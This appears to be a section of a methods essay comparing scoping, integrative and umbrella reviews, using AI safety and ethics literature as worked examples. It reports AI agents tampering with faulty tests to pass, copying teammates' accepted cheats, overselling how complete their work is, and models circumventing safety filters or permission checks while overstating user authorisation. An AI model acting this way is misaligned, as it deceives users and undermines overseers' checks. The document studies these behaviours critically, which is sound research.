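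One study collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them using two keyword lists, one with 114 safety terms and the other with 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked the papers that matched, and 6,442 remained. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

By a rough estimate from these counts, a reviewer who used only the safety list would find 3,483 of the papers, or 54 percent, and one who used only the ethics list would find 55 percent. Many of the missing papers would be irrelevant to a narrow question, but some would not. Roytburg and Miller point out that "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety both concern the difficulty of seeing how a model works, and that "accountability" and "scalable oversight" both concern human supervision. A reviewer who asked how well people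 supervise AI systems but used only one list could publish a map that looks thorough and still leaves out the other field's work on the question.

Part of this division comes from the lists, since Roytburg and Miller took the terms from surveys in each community. Their data on who works with whom provide a partial check. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community, but 51 percent of these authors had matched terms from both lists. The separate rates for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if every author belongs to one side or the other. This suggests that the analysis left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side, which would make the field look more divided than it is.

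Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. This moderate gap matters for reviewers who follow Arksey and O'Malley's advice to ask their own contacts for studies, since those contacts will more often come from their own side. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and not citations, so their data cannot show whether reference lists are equally one-sided.

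They also left out preprints, partly because these have not passed peer review and partly because authors often post a paper online while a conference considers it, so the same paper could be counted twice. Hagendorff included preprints and admits that some were poor. Leaving them out is a bigger problem in alignment research, where much of the newest work appears first as preprints. The same problem affects a map of AI safety, discussed in a later section, that includes only peer-reviewed work.

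### How citation chains give claims weight

Hagendorff's main finding about the literature is that it repeats claims through citation chains, in which papers cite one another for a claim that rests on little original evidence. Suppose one paper suggests that a certain kind of model might deceive its users. A second cites it as saying that such models can deceive users, a survey cites both, and a policy report cites the survey. A reader now has four sources for the claim, but none of them reports an experiment. Counting mentions makes this worse, because all four add to the total.

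To test a claim, Hagendorff followed the references backwards until they reached data. The journal article describes three cases in some detail.

| Repeated claim | What Hagendorff found behind it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can help people create pathogens | A handful of experiments, none able to show that models help more than search engines | Whether larger studies or newer models would show a difference |
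| Language models leak personal information | Evidence that models are poor at linking personal details to a particular person | Risks from the data that users type in, and from newer models |
| Generative AI causes heavy carbon emissions | For the same task, lower emissions from AI than from a person | Total emissions, if people use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done |

The third case is the least convincing as a rebuttal, because the concern in the literature is the total energy these systems use, and a comparison per task does not settle that. The second case depends largely on how a privacy violation is defined, since Hagendorff holds that there is no real violation unless the model connects the information to someone.

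Each of the three rebuttals also rests mainly on a single cited study. The privacy study dates from 2022, before most of the models that the 179 documents discuss. An author who cites Hagendorff for the view that models do not leak private data would start a new citation chain, this time for a reassuring claim.

The scoping method itself does not support the finding either. Counting and labelling cannot show whether a claim is well founded, which is why Arksey and O'Malley refuse to weigh evidence. Hagendorff had to trace sources as an extra step and did so only for selected examples, so the share of the 378 issues that rests on citation chains is unknown. The inclusion criteria also excluded purely technical research and white papers, so experiments were bound to be scarce among the 179 documents, though tracing references could still lead to them. The examples do show that the pattern exists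 and that a reviewer can detect it by tracing claims back to their sources, which few reviewers do.

### Testing the verdict against later evidence

The claim about pathogens has attracted the most new evidence. The passage on it is the same in the preprint and the journal article, so the judgement readers saw in September 2024 dated from February or earlier. Hagendorff complained that nobody had shown language models to be more useful than a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues later made almost exactly that comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

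They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represented the skills needed to work with viruses. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

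The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This appears to support Hagendorff, but the result is very imprecise because only nine people succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in success and a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

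Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than a result specified in advance.

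The trial also gives some idea of why models that score well on biology tests helped so little. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Beginners may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the researchers think people may learn a procedure better by watching it than by reading about it.

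Hagendorff's scepticism was therefore fair as applied to novices in the summer of 2025, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models. Their paper came out in February 2026, and the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the last week of the trial.

Developers' own assessments have since changed. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In June 2026 it judged that its mid-sized model Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. In July it placed the larger Claude Opus 5 at the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts that model there too. The company believes, with some uncertainty,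 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

These classifications are a different kind of evidence from a trial. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, and a threshold is partly a decision about precautions, since a company may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out. The trial measured what novices achieved with models from mid-2025, while the classifications estimate what models a year newer could contribute, so both can be right. A search like Hagendorff's, which included only scientific papers, would miss the classifications.

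The change is clearer for cyberattacks, another area where Hagendorff saw more claims than evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

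Hagendorff also described deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as one of several "fictitious threats", along with power-seeking and evasion of shutdown. Developers now test for related behaviour. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The model did so to finish users' tasks, and the company found no long-term strategic deception. This behaviour is far less serious than the gravest warnings in the literature, but it means that developers can now measure at least some of these threats.

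Both sides of the pathogen dispute left out the date. The claim that language models can help people create pathogens was still a forecast when most of the papers in Hagendorff's review repeated it, and the experiments then available could not establish it as fact. The claim that there is no good evidence for this was reasonable in February 2024 but would mislead a reader now. With dates, the claims no longer conflict. In early 2024, the few published experiments had not shown that language models gave an advantage over search engines. In the summer of 2025, a trial found that novices gained little from them, though it was too small to rule out a doubling of their success. In September 2026, one developer judged that its strongest model could give meaningful help with known weapons. A scoping reviewer who charted only whether each source supported the claim would record a disagreement among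 experts, though much of the difference comes from which models they were describing and when.

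## Integrative reviews: combining experiments, cases and arguments

Scoping reviewers can show that sources disagree about whether AI agents cheat, but they do not try to settle the disagreement. Integrative reviewers do, and they can use controlled experiments, incidents from real use and mathematical proofs as evidence. No formula exists for combining these, because a proof has no standard error and so can't be weighted by precision the way trials are in a meta-analysis.

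### The method and where judgement enters

Robin Whittemore and Kathleen Knafl, two nursing researchers, set out a widely used method in *The integrative review* (2005). The reviewer begins by stating the problem precisely, which for the question "when do AI agents cheat on tasks?" means deciding what counts as cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists four mechanisms that researchers call reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment a program runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The survey warns against pooling them into one rate.

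The search works much as it does in a systematic review, except that theoretical work is harder to find by keyword, so the reviewer also needs reference lists and personal contacts. Appraisal is more difficult because the sources have so little in common. A reviewer can ask whether an experimenter assigned agents to conditions at random, but for a proof the main question is whether the assumptions resemble the real case. Whittemore and Knafl suggest either a separate checklist for each design or a few broad criteria for all of them. In their own example, they rated each report high or low on rigour and on relevance, and kept the low-rated reports but gave them less weight.

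Analysis has four steps. In data reduction, the reviewer groups the sources by type and records the same few items from each on a form. In data display, the reviewer arranges these items in a table or diagram. In data comparison, the reviewer looks for patterns, contrasts and exceptions in the display. Finally, the reviewer draws a general conclusion and checks it against the original sources.

The standard objection is that the last two steps depend on the author's judgement. Two integrative reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same table, and a reader couldn't tell which of them had misread it, whereas statisticians who apply the same random-effects method to the same three studies will get the same average.

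A review team can state in its protocol, before it sees any results, which pattern of results would support which conclusion. Two people can analyse the sources separately and compare notes. The reviewer can log decisions, look for sources that contradict the emerging conclusion, and publish the full display. These measures let a reader see where judgement came in, though they do not remove it.

### Reviewing arguments

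Judgement is hardest to trace when the sources are arguments. *What methods do reviews of normative ethics literature use* (Mertz, Strech and Kahrass, 2017) examines 84 reviews, published between 1997 and 2015, of ethical literature on medical topics. All the reviews covered arguments about what people ought to do, and some also covered empirical studies.

| What the reviewers reported | Number of reviews (out of 84) |
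|---|---|
| Databases searched | 78 |
| Search terms | 73 |
| A search string that others could rerun | 33 |
| The kind of item extracted, such as issues or arguments | 55 |
| How they synthesised the material | 47 |
| How they appraised quality | 13 |
| The ethical theory or framework behind the analysis | 12 |

Of the 84 reviews, 93 percent named their databases, but only 47 (56 percent) gave usable information about synthesis. (The article prints 60 percent, which does not match 47 out of 84.) Forty-one of the 47 used qualitative methods, mostly sorting passages into themes, and Mertz and colleagues classed the method as unspecified in 18 of those 41.

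Five teams said they skipped quality appraisal because no suitable criteria exist for ethical literature. Mertz and colleagues accept that appraisal may be unnecessary if the aim is a complete list of issues, provided the reviewers explain the omission. They also note that a team may have used a sound method without describing it. Their sample is old and entirely medical, so the percentages may not hold for AI ethics, but the same problem arises there.

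Of the review teams that said what they extracted, about half extracted ethical issues, as Hagendorff did for generative AI, and only a quarter extracted arguments or reasons. The choice matters a great deal in alignment research, where much of the literature is argument about systems that do not exist yet. A reviewer who extracts issues will record that forty papers mention reward hacking, while one who extracts arguments has to record the reasoning, for example that developers train agents to pass automated checks, every check has gaps, and agents trained for longer find more of the gaps, so further training will produce more cheating.

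Each premise then needs its own support. Hardly anyone would dispute the first two. The third is an empirical claim, and *EvalSafetyGap* cites one relevant comparison. On a test of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with rewards, did so in 13.9 percent. This evidence is suggestive but comes from a single model family. This approach also lets reviewers appraise an argument by checking whether the conclusion follows, which premises anyone has tested, and on which models. It would expose citation chains too, since a premise backed only by other papers that assert it would have no evidence listed beside it.

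### Animals and patients side by side

GALENOS, a research programme that reviews evidence on anxiety, depression and psychosis, follows a fixed procedure for combining that evidence. Its protocol *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* (Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2023) covers drugs that activate TAAR1, a receptor involved in brain signalling. All the antipsychotics licensed at the time worked by blocking a different receptor, dopamine D2, and they do not help every patient.

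The team searches for animal and human studies separately, assesses each group with a different risk-of-bias tool, and pools them in separate meta-analyses. It then enters the results in one table, with a row for each source of evidence and columns for the size and direction of the effect, flaws within the studies, how closely the studies resemble clinical practice, and possible missing results. One reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or major concerns for each, and another checks the judgement.

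The table goes to a triangulation meeting, where epidemiologists, review methodologists, psychiatrists and drug specialists try to reach one conclusion. They discuss how much to trust each row and which way its flaws probably pushed the result. They also decide whether the review has answered its question or needs new methods. Triangulation is useful only if the sources are likely to be wrong for different reasons. If the results in both rows are inflated because failed studies went unpublished, their agreement is weak evidence.

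The first version of *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonism for psychosis* (Siafis, Chiocchia and colleagues, 2024) found a clear conflict. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the TAAR1 drugs.

| Comparison | Patients: overall symptoms | Animals: excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| Against placebo or an inactive control | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.34), 4 trials | 1.01 (0.74 to 1.27), 13 studies |
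| Against a licensed antipsychotic | −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20), 1 trial | −0.62 (−1.32 to 0.08), 4 studies |

The drugs had a large effect in rodents and almost none in patients. Other columns of the GALENOS table help explain why. Researchers cannot measure hallucinations in mice, so they measured how much the animals ran about after a drug or a genetic change had made them overactive. Most of the animal studies were too poorly reported for the reviewers to judge their risk of bias, and small studies appeared to have exaggerated the effect. In the two largest human trials, patients on placebo improved a great deal, which can hide a real benefit. The animal result is therefore probably too high, and the human result may be too low.

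The doses in the human trials might also have been too small, since higher doses generally worked better in animals. But Siafis and colleagues found no such pattern for ulotaront, the drug used in most of the human trials, which weakens that explanation.

The human and animal results agree much better in the table's last row, where the TAAR1 drugs did worse than existing antipsychotics in both species. This agreement rests on one human trial and an animal estimate whose interval includes zero. Still, comparing two drugs on the same imperfect measure may cancel out some of the measure's errors. This could be a reason for alignment researchers to test a new remedy for cheating against an established one in the same model, as well as against no remedy.

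### Model organisms and laboratory animals

Alignment researchers use model organisms much as pharmacologists use overactive mice. They plant a flaw in a model, try a treatment and hope the result carries over. The animal studies in the TAAR1 review used 38 methods of inducing psychosis-like behaviour, and the protocol accepted all the main ones because none is a gold standard. Reviewers of alignment experiments should likewise record how the researchers planted each flaw, since a remedy might work only against flaws planted that way.

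The AI version is better in some respects. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks actually cheats on them, whereas a running mouse is only a stand-in for a person with delusions. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal workings and run the same model with and without the treatment.

The comparison between AI model organisms and laboratory animals fails in two places. Each mouse is a separate animal, but a hundred runs of one model organism are like a hundred measurements of one mouse, so the relevant sample size is often the number of models trained separately. Human biology also changes so slowly that a well-validated animal test remains useful for decades, while a developer can within months replace the AI model that a model organism represents.

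The most serious difference is that psychosis already exists in people, so a clinical trial can reveal that an animal result was misleading. For some of the flaws that alignment researchers fear most, no natural cases are known. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a remedy tested on deceptive model organisms would work on that model has no evidence to put in the second row. Reward hacking does occur in ordinary models, so it is a suitable subject for a triangulated review.

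### A worked question: when do AI agents cheat on tasks?

#### Controlled experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of controlled experiments on the question. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each one's design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and told them to stop and report if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

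Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Only the teams had been told that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the difference to that sentence. When lone agents were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

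Cheating also spread. When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

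Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Agents may take the acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and the single sentence. The record may also show them how to cheat, since it contains working code that passes an otherwise impossible test. This would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats.

The effect of a warning depended on its timing. After an honest agent's message naming the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. Fresh agents working from the first agent's notes showed little of this effect (39 percent against 32).

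Vaid's results are strong evidence about one model. About 80 percent of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The main effect appeared in every other OpenAI model tested, but the one Anthropic model followed the rule every time. Vaid pooled the results in two ways and got odds ratios of 119 and 63, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

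#### Reports from real use

The controlled experiments cannot show how often agents meet these conditions at work, but developers have some of that information. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. Anthropic gave the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1. Both models were trying to finish the user's task, and Mythos 5.1 had sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. The figures leave out ordinary cheating on tests. They also leave out anything the monitoring missed, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its best models at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

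*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions, from a public dataset and from the research team's own use. A language model read each session and looked for overselling, where an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. Another model then challenged each severe case. In the public dataset, 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling.

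That figure appears to be at least 180 times as high as Anthropic's, but the denominators differ. If each session contained 200 outputs and 1.8 percent of sessions contained exactly one bad output, the rate per output would be 0.009 percent. The two rates also measure different behaviours, so they neither confirm nor contradict each other.

#### Theory

Theorists ask whether a check can rank worse behaviour above better behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from a proxy reward, which measures what someone can check. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that it earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

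J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A developer may not be able to avoid this with a narrow proxy that leaves some things out but never rewards anything bad. For example, users might want a working program with documentation, while the check covers only the program.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program and documentation | 3 | 1 |
| Program only | 2 | 1 |
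| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Program and documentation nine times in ten, otherwise neither | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Among the first three policies, a worse policy never has a higher proxy reward. When an agent can choose randomly between policies, as in the last row, "program only" has a higher proxy reward than the mixture (1 against 0.9), although the mixture is better for users (2.7 against 2). This happens because average reward is linear, so mixing two policies mixes their rewards in the same proportions.

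Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. If an agent can choose from a sufficiently rich set of policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition that the 2026 paper adds to correct the original theorem.

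These proofs establish that a gap exists, but not what an agent will do about it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the resulting policy is harmful or even beneficial. What a particular system does also depends on how it searches for solutions and how long it is allowed to search, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes somewhat further. According to the summary in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), it proves that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must put too little effort into the qualities they omit.

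#### Reading the rows together

| Evidence | What it supports | Likely source of error | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment (Vaid) | Agents of one model rarely cheat alone and usually cheat after seeing an accepted cheat | One kind of task, with a test that no honest program can pass | How often agents meet such conditions at work |
| Reports of real use (Anthropic; *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*) | Serious misconduct of related kinds is uncommon | Monitors miss hidden cases, and each team counts a different behaviour | What the agent faced when it misbehaved |
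| Theory (Skalse and colleagues) | Almost any imperfect check leaves room for cheating | Real agents may not have the full range of policies | Whether an agent will find the gap and use it |

The 94 percent rate in one row of the table is compatible with the rate below 0.01 percent in another because they measure different things. Vaid measured how often agents cheat in a given situation, while Anthropic measured how often misconduct occurs across all situations. If agents saw an accepted cheat in one of every 20,000 outputs and copied it 94 percent of the time, the overall rate would be only 0.0047 percent.

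The experiment and the monitoring data would conflict only if they gave different rates for the same situation. To compare them, a developer could pick out the sessions in which a test was faulty and the agent could see that a colleague's cheat had been accepted. If agents cheated in 2 percent of those sessions, a reviewer would have to check whether the models, the instructions or the artificial tasks explained the difference, and would trust the experiment less as a guide to everyday use. A rate close to Vaid's would be the most persuasive kind of agreement, because an artificial task and an imperfect monitor are unlikely to produce the same error.

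The experimental and incident evidence already agrees in part. Vaid's agents cheated when a broken test blocked the only honest way to pass, and some of the Mythos 5.1 incidents began when a broken permission check blocked the user's task. Both support the view that agents tend to cheat when a faulty check obstructs their work. But the two sources cover different developers' models, and Vaid found that Anthropic's model behaved differently in the experiment.

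Agreement between theory and experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Vaid used problems on which every correct program fails, so the gap that Skalse and colleagues prove to be nearly unavoidable was there by design. The theory also concerns what happens when someone optimises an agent against a proxy, whereas Vaid's agents had fixed weights and changed their behaviour because of what they read. No experiment could refute the theorem either, because the gap would still exist even if every agent obeyed the rule, as all 3,055 did on the second problem in one of Vaid's network experiments. Reviewers should use the theory to decide where to look for cheating, and the other two rows to judge how often it happens.

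People at a triangulation meeting in December 2026 could defend a fairly narrow answer. Agents based on several OpenAI models are much more likely to cheat when no honest solution passes the check and a shared record shows that someone else's cheat was accepted. Warnings work best if they come before the cheat is accepted. How often these conditions arise in real use is unknown, but developers could find out by reporting misconduct separately for sessions in which a check was broken.

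## Umbrella reviews: summarising other reviews

To find out when AI agents cheat, an umbrella reviewer reads earlier reviews of the experiments, whereas an integrative reviewer reads the experiments themselves. Relying on earlier reviews saves a great deal of work on a subject with dozens of them, such as AI in education, but the umbrella reviewer inherits the mistakes in those reviews and learns about new studies late.

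### How the method works

The protocol *Effectiveness of Music Therapy in People Living with Dementia* divides an umbrella review into nine steps, most of which are also used in systematic reviews. Appraisal differs because the team judges how well others carried out their reviews, and summarising differs because the same primary study may appear in several of those reviews.

For appraisal, health researchers often use AMSTAR 2, a checklist of 16 items for systematic reviews of treatments. Seven items count as critical. *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy*, an umbrella review in dentistry, lists them. They cover whether the original reviewers:

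- wrote a protocol before starting
- searched the literature thoroughly
- listed the studies they excluded and gave reasons
- assessed the risk of bias in the studies they included
- used suitable methods for any meta-analysis
- took the risk of bias into account when interpreting the results
- checked for publication bias.

Raters do not add up points. They look at which items a review fails, using rules that *Poststroke eHealth Technologies–Based Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Recovery* sets out:

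| Rating | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| High | None, or one that is not critical |
| Moderate | More than one, none of them critical |
| Low | One critical flaw |
| Critically low | More than one critical flaw |

The rating rules are strict. Suppose a team reviewing experiments on warnings against reward hacking searches very thoroughly but publishes neither a protocol nor a list of excluded studies. Its review gets the lowest rating, the same as one that fails all seven critical items.

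The tool is too lenient for AI research in one respect, because none of its critical items concerns the age of the systems tested. A careful review of experiments on GPT-3.5 could still earn a high rating today. Umbrella reviewers would have to record the model versions and test dates themselves. This is hard when most reviews do not name a model in the title or abstract, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in medicine.

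### Measuring overlap

If several reviews include the same study, an umbrella reviewer who pools their results counts it more than once. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains that this narrows the confidence interval without any new data. For example, a study with a standard error of 0.10 has a weight of 100 in a fixed-effect meta-analysis. If the umbrella reviewer enters it four times because four reviews include it, its weight rises to 400 and its standard error appears to be 0.05.

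To measure the problem, the team draws up a citation matrix, a table with a row for each primary study, a column for each review and a mark wherever a review includes a study. It then calculates the corrected covered area:

CCA = (N − r) / (r × c − r)

Here N is the total number of marks, r is the number of distinct studies and c is the number of reviews. Suppose four reviews of the warning contain 20 distinct studies. Ten of the studies appear in one review, six in two, three in three and one in all four, which makes 35 marks. The result is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 25 percent.

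The subtraction removes each study's first appearance, which is not a repeat, so the measure is 0 percent if no study appears twice and 100 percent if every review contains every study. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* gives the usual scale: up to 5 percent is slight overlap, 6 to 10 moderate, 11 to 15 high, and above 15 very high. At 25 percent, the four reviews provide much less independent evidence than four reviews with no studies in common would.

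However, *eHealth and Web-Based Interventions for Informal Carers of People With Dementia* warns that one very large review can easily skew a single overall figure. Suppose a fifth team reviews 200 studies, including all 20 from the first four reviews. There are now 235 marks, 200 distinct studies and five reviews, so the overlap falls to 35 / 800, or about 4 percent. The scale would class this as slight, although the four small reviews overlap as much as before and the fifth includes all their studies. Calculating the figure for each pair of reviews would reveal this overlap.

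Low overlap can also be a bad sign. If reviewers asked the same question but found mostly different studies, some of them probably searched badly. *The Factors That Contribute to Dysfunctional Behavior in Active Military Personnel* raises this possibility.

When meta-analyses overlap heavily, umbrella reviewers often report only one of them. According to *Unveiling the Value of Meta-Analysis in Disease Prevention and Control*, they may choose the one with the most studies or the one with the best methods. The team should commit to a rule in its protocol. Choosing by size is riskier, because accepting weak studies makes a meta-analysis larger.

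*Data analysis and presentation methods in umbrella reviews/overviews of reviews* examined a random sample of 100 health care umbrella reviews from 2023 and 2024 and found that their authors rarely reported overlap or how certain the evidence was.

### Twelve reviews of responsible AI

Companies, regulators and academics all use the term "responsible AI". *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing reviews to try to find out what it means. The team searched four databases for reviews published from 2013 to May 2024 and had 555 records after removing duplicates. Two researchers independently read each title and abstract, and a third settled disagreements, which left 149 papers. The team cut these to 25 through partial reading and group discussion. After reading the 25 in full, they removed another 13, some because the methods were not described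 well enough to repeat.

The remaining 12 reviews cover subjects as varied as dentistry, auditing, ChatGPT in business, teaching AI to children and European national strategies. Reviews on such different questions cannot confirm or contradict one another, so the result is closer to a scoping review of reviews. The team reports no overlap figure and no AMSTAR 2 ratings, though the lack of ratings is understandable because several AMSTAR 2 items make little sense for a review of definitions.

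The main finding is that five of the 12 reviews did not define or explain responsible AI, and their authors all assumed that readers knew what it was. In the others, "responsible" could refer to legal or moral accountability, a company's duty to society, a set of principles, careful use by the public, or a person's motives for following the rules. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also found that reviewers complained of too many frameworks for responsible AI and too few that anyone could put into practice.

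These are good findings for an umbrella review because they concern the reviews themselves, and anyone can check them by reading the 12 papers. Findings about AI itself are weaker because they are second-hand. One of the 12 papers is a meta-analysis of AI in higher education, and the umbrella review repeats that paper's report of better learning experiences without rating its methods. Such meta-analyses have a poor record, as the last part of this section explains.

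None of the 12 reviews dealt with technical methods for making systems fair or explainable. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest this may be because they searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" but not for "machine learning" or "large language models".

### Adding up the delays

The search for *Unravelling Responsible AI* closed in May 2024. The reference list includes web pages that the team opened in May 2025, so it was still working on the paper a year later. That year comes on top of the delays in publishing the primary studies and the reviews of them. No one has measured all three delays for the same literature, but figures from earlier sections give a rough total:

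| Stage | Delay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the newest tested model to publication of the study | 9 months | Iacono's median for 40 hand-picked papers |
| Main search for a review to its publication | 11 months | Hagendorff's map of generative AI ethics |
| Search for an umbrella review to its publication | At least 12 months | Reyes-Cruz and colleagues |
| Total | At least 32 months | |

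OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. The estimated lag of 32 months is optimistic, because it assumes that each search took place on the day the earlier work appeared. A study that comes out the week after a reviewer's search has to wait for another review.

The delay does little harm to a finding about missing definitions, but more to claims about what AI systems get wrong. Only two of the 12 reviews discuss generative AI tools specifically, and two others date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

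A team can shorten the last stage. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) is a rapid tertiary review, or quick review of reviews. The team searched two digital libraries in April and May 2025, found 55 articles and kept nine. One author did all the screening and data extraction. But the team accepted only articles from 2020 to 2024, so the review includes nothing from 2025.

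The speed may have led to errors. The abstract lists transparency and accountability as the most common principles of AI governance in the nine reviews, but the results section lists transparency and privacy, with accountability behind fairness. The sentence in the results begins "Across all studies" but cites only two of the nine. Ribeiro and colleagues also date one of the nine, a paper on who has a stake in responsible AI, to 2024, while Reyes-Cruz and colleagues list it as a 2022 conference paper. The later date makes that evidence look two years newer than it is.

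### Are the ethics principles converging?

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and, according to Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Later reviewers have produced similar lists. This could mean that more and more institutions independently agree, or that reviewers keep counting the same documents or reusing the same categories.

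The two reviews of reviews show signs of reuse. One of the 12 papers in *Unravelling Responsible AI* is a rapid review that divides responsible AI into transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, and privacy. These are four of the five principles from 2019, in the same words, and the fifth, responsibility, has become the heading. The later reviewers probably adopted the earlier categories rather than arriving at them independently.

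A second list appears in both reviews of reviews under different names. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues take it from a mapping study of AI risk assessment, and Ribeiro and colleagues from the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, a collection of good practices. Both versions include human-centred values, fairness, contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision) and accountability. The only real difference is that the *Catalogue* adds social and environmental well-being. Lu, Zhu and Whittle co-wrote both the mapping study and the *Catalogue*.

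The corrected covered area would not reveal any of this, because the reuse is in the guidelines and categories that the reviews draw on. The two teams included 12 and nine reviews, with only the *Catalogue* in common. That gives 21 marks, 20 distinct reviews and an overlap of 1 / 20, or 5 percent, which counts as slight.

A proper test would need a table marking which reviews include which guidelines. Suppose that after the count of 84 guidelines, two more teams count 120 and 200, each including all the documents counted before. The table would have 404 marks for 200 distinct guidelines, so 204 marks would be repeats out of a possible 400, an overlap of 51 percent. Three teams would have reported convergence, but the third count would contain everything in the first two. To find out whether agreement had grown, a reviewer would have to count only guidelines issued since 2019.

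Separate documents may not be independent either. The G20 drew its 2019 AI principles from the OECD's, so counting both means counting one set of ideas twice. Institutions can also use the same word without agreeing on what it means. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility. Years later, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues found that the reviewers they studied still used the word in several senses. The 2019 count is good evidence that guideline writers shared a vocabulary, but the later reviews add little to that evidence.

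### Going back to the studies: AI and learning

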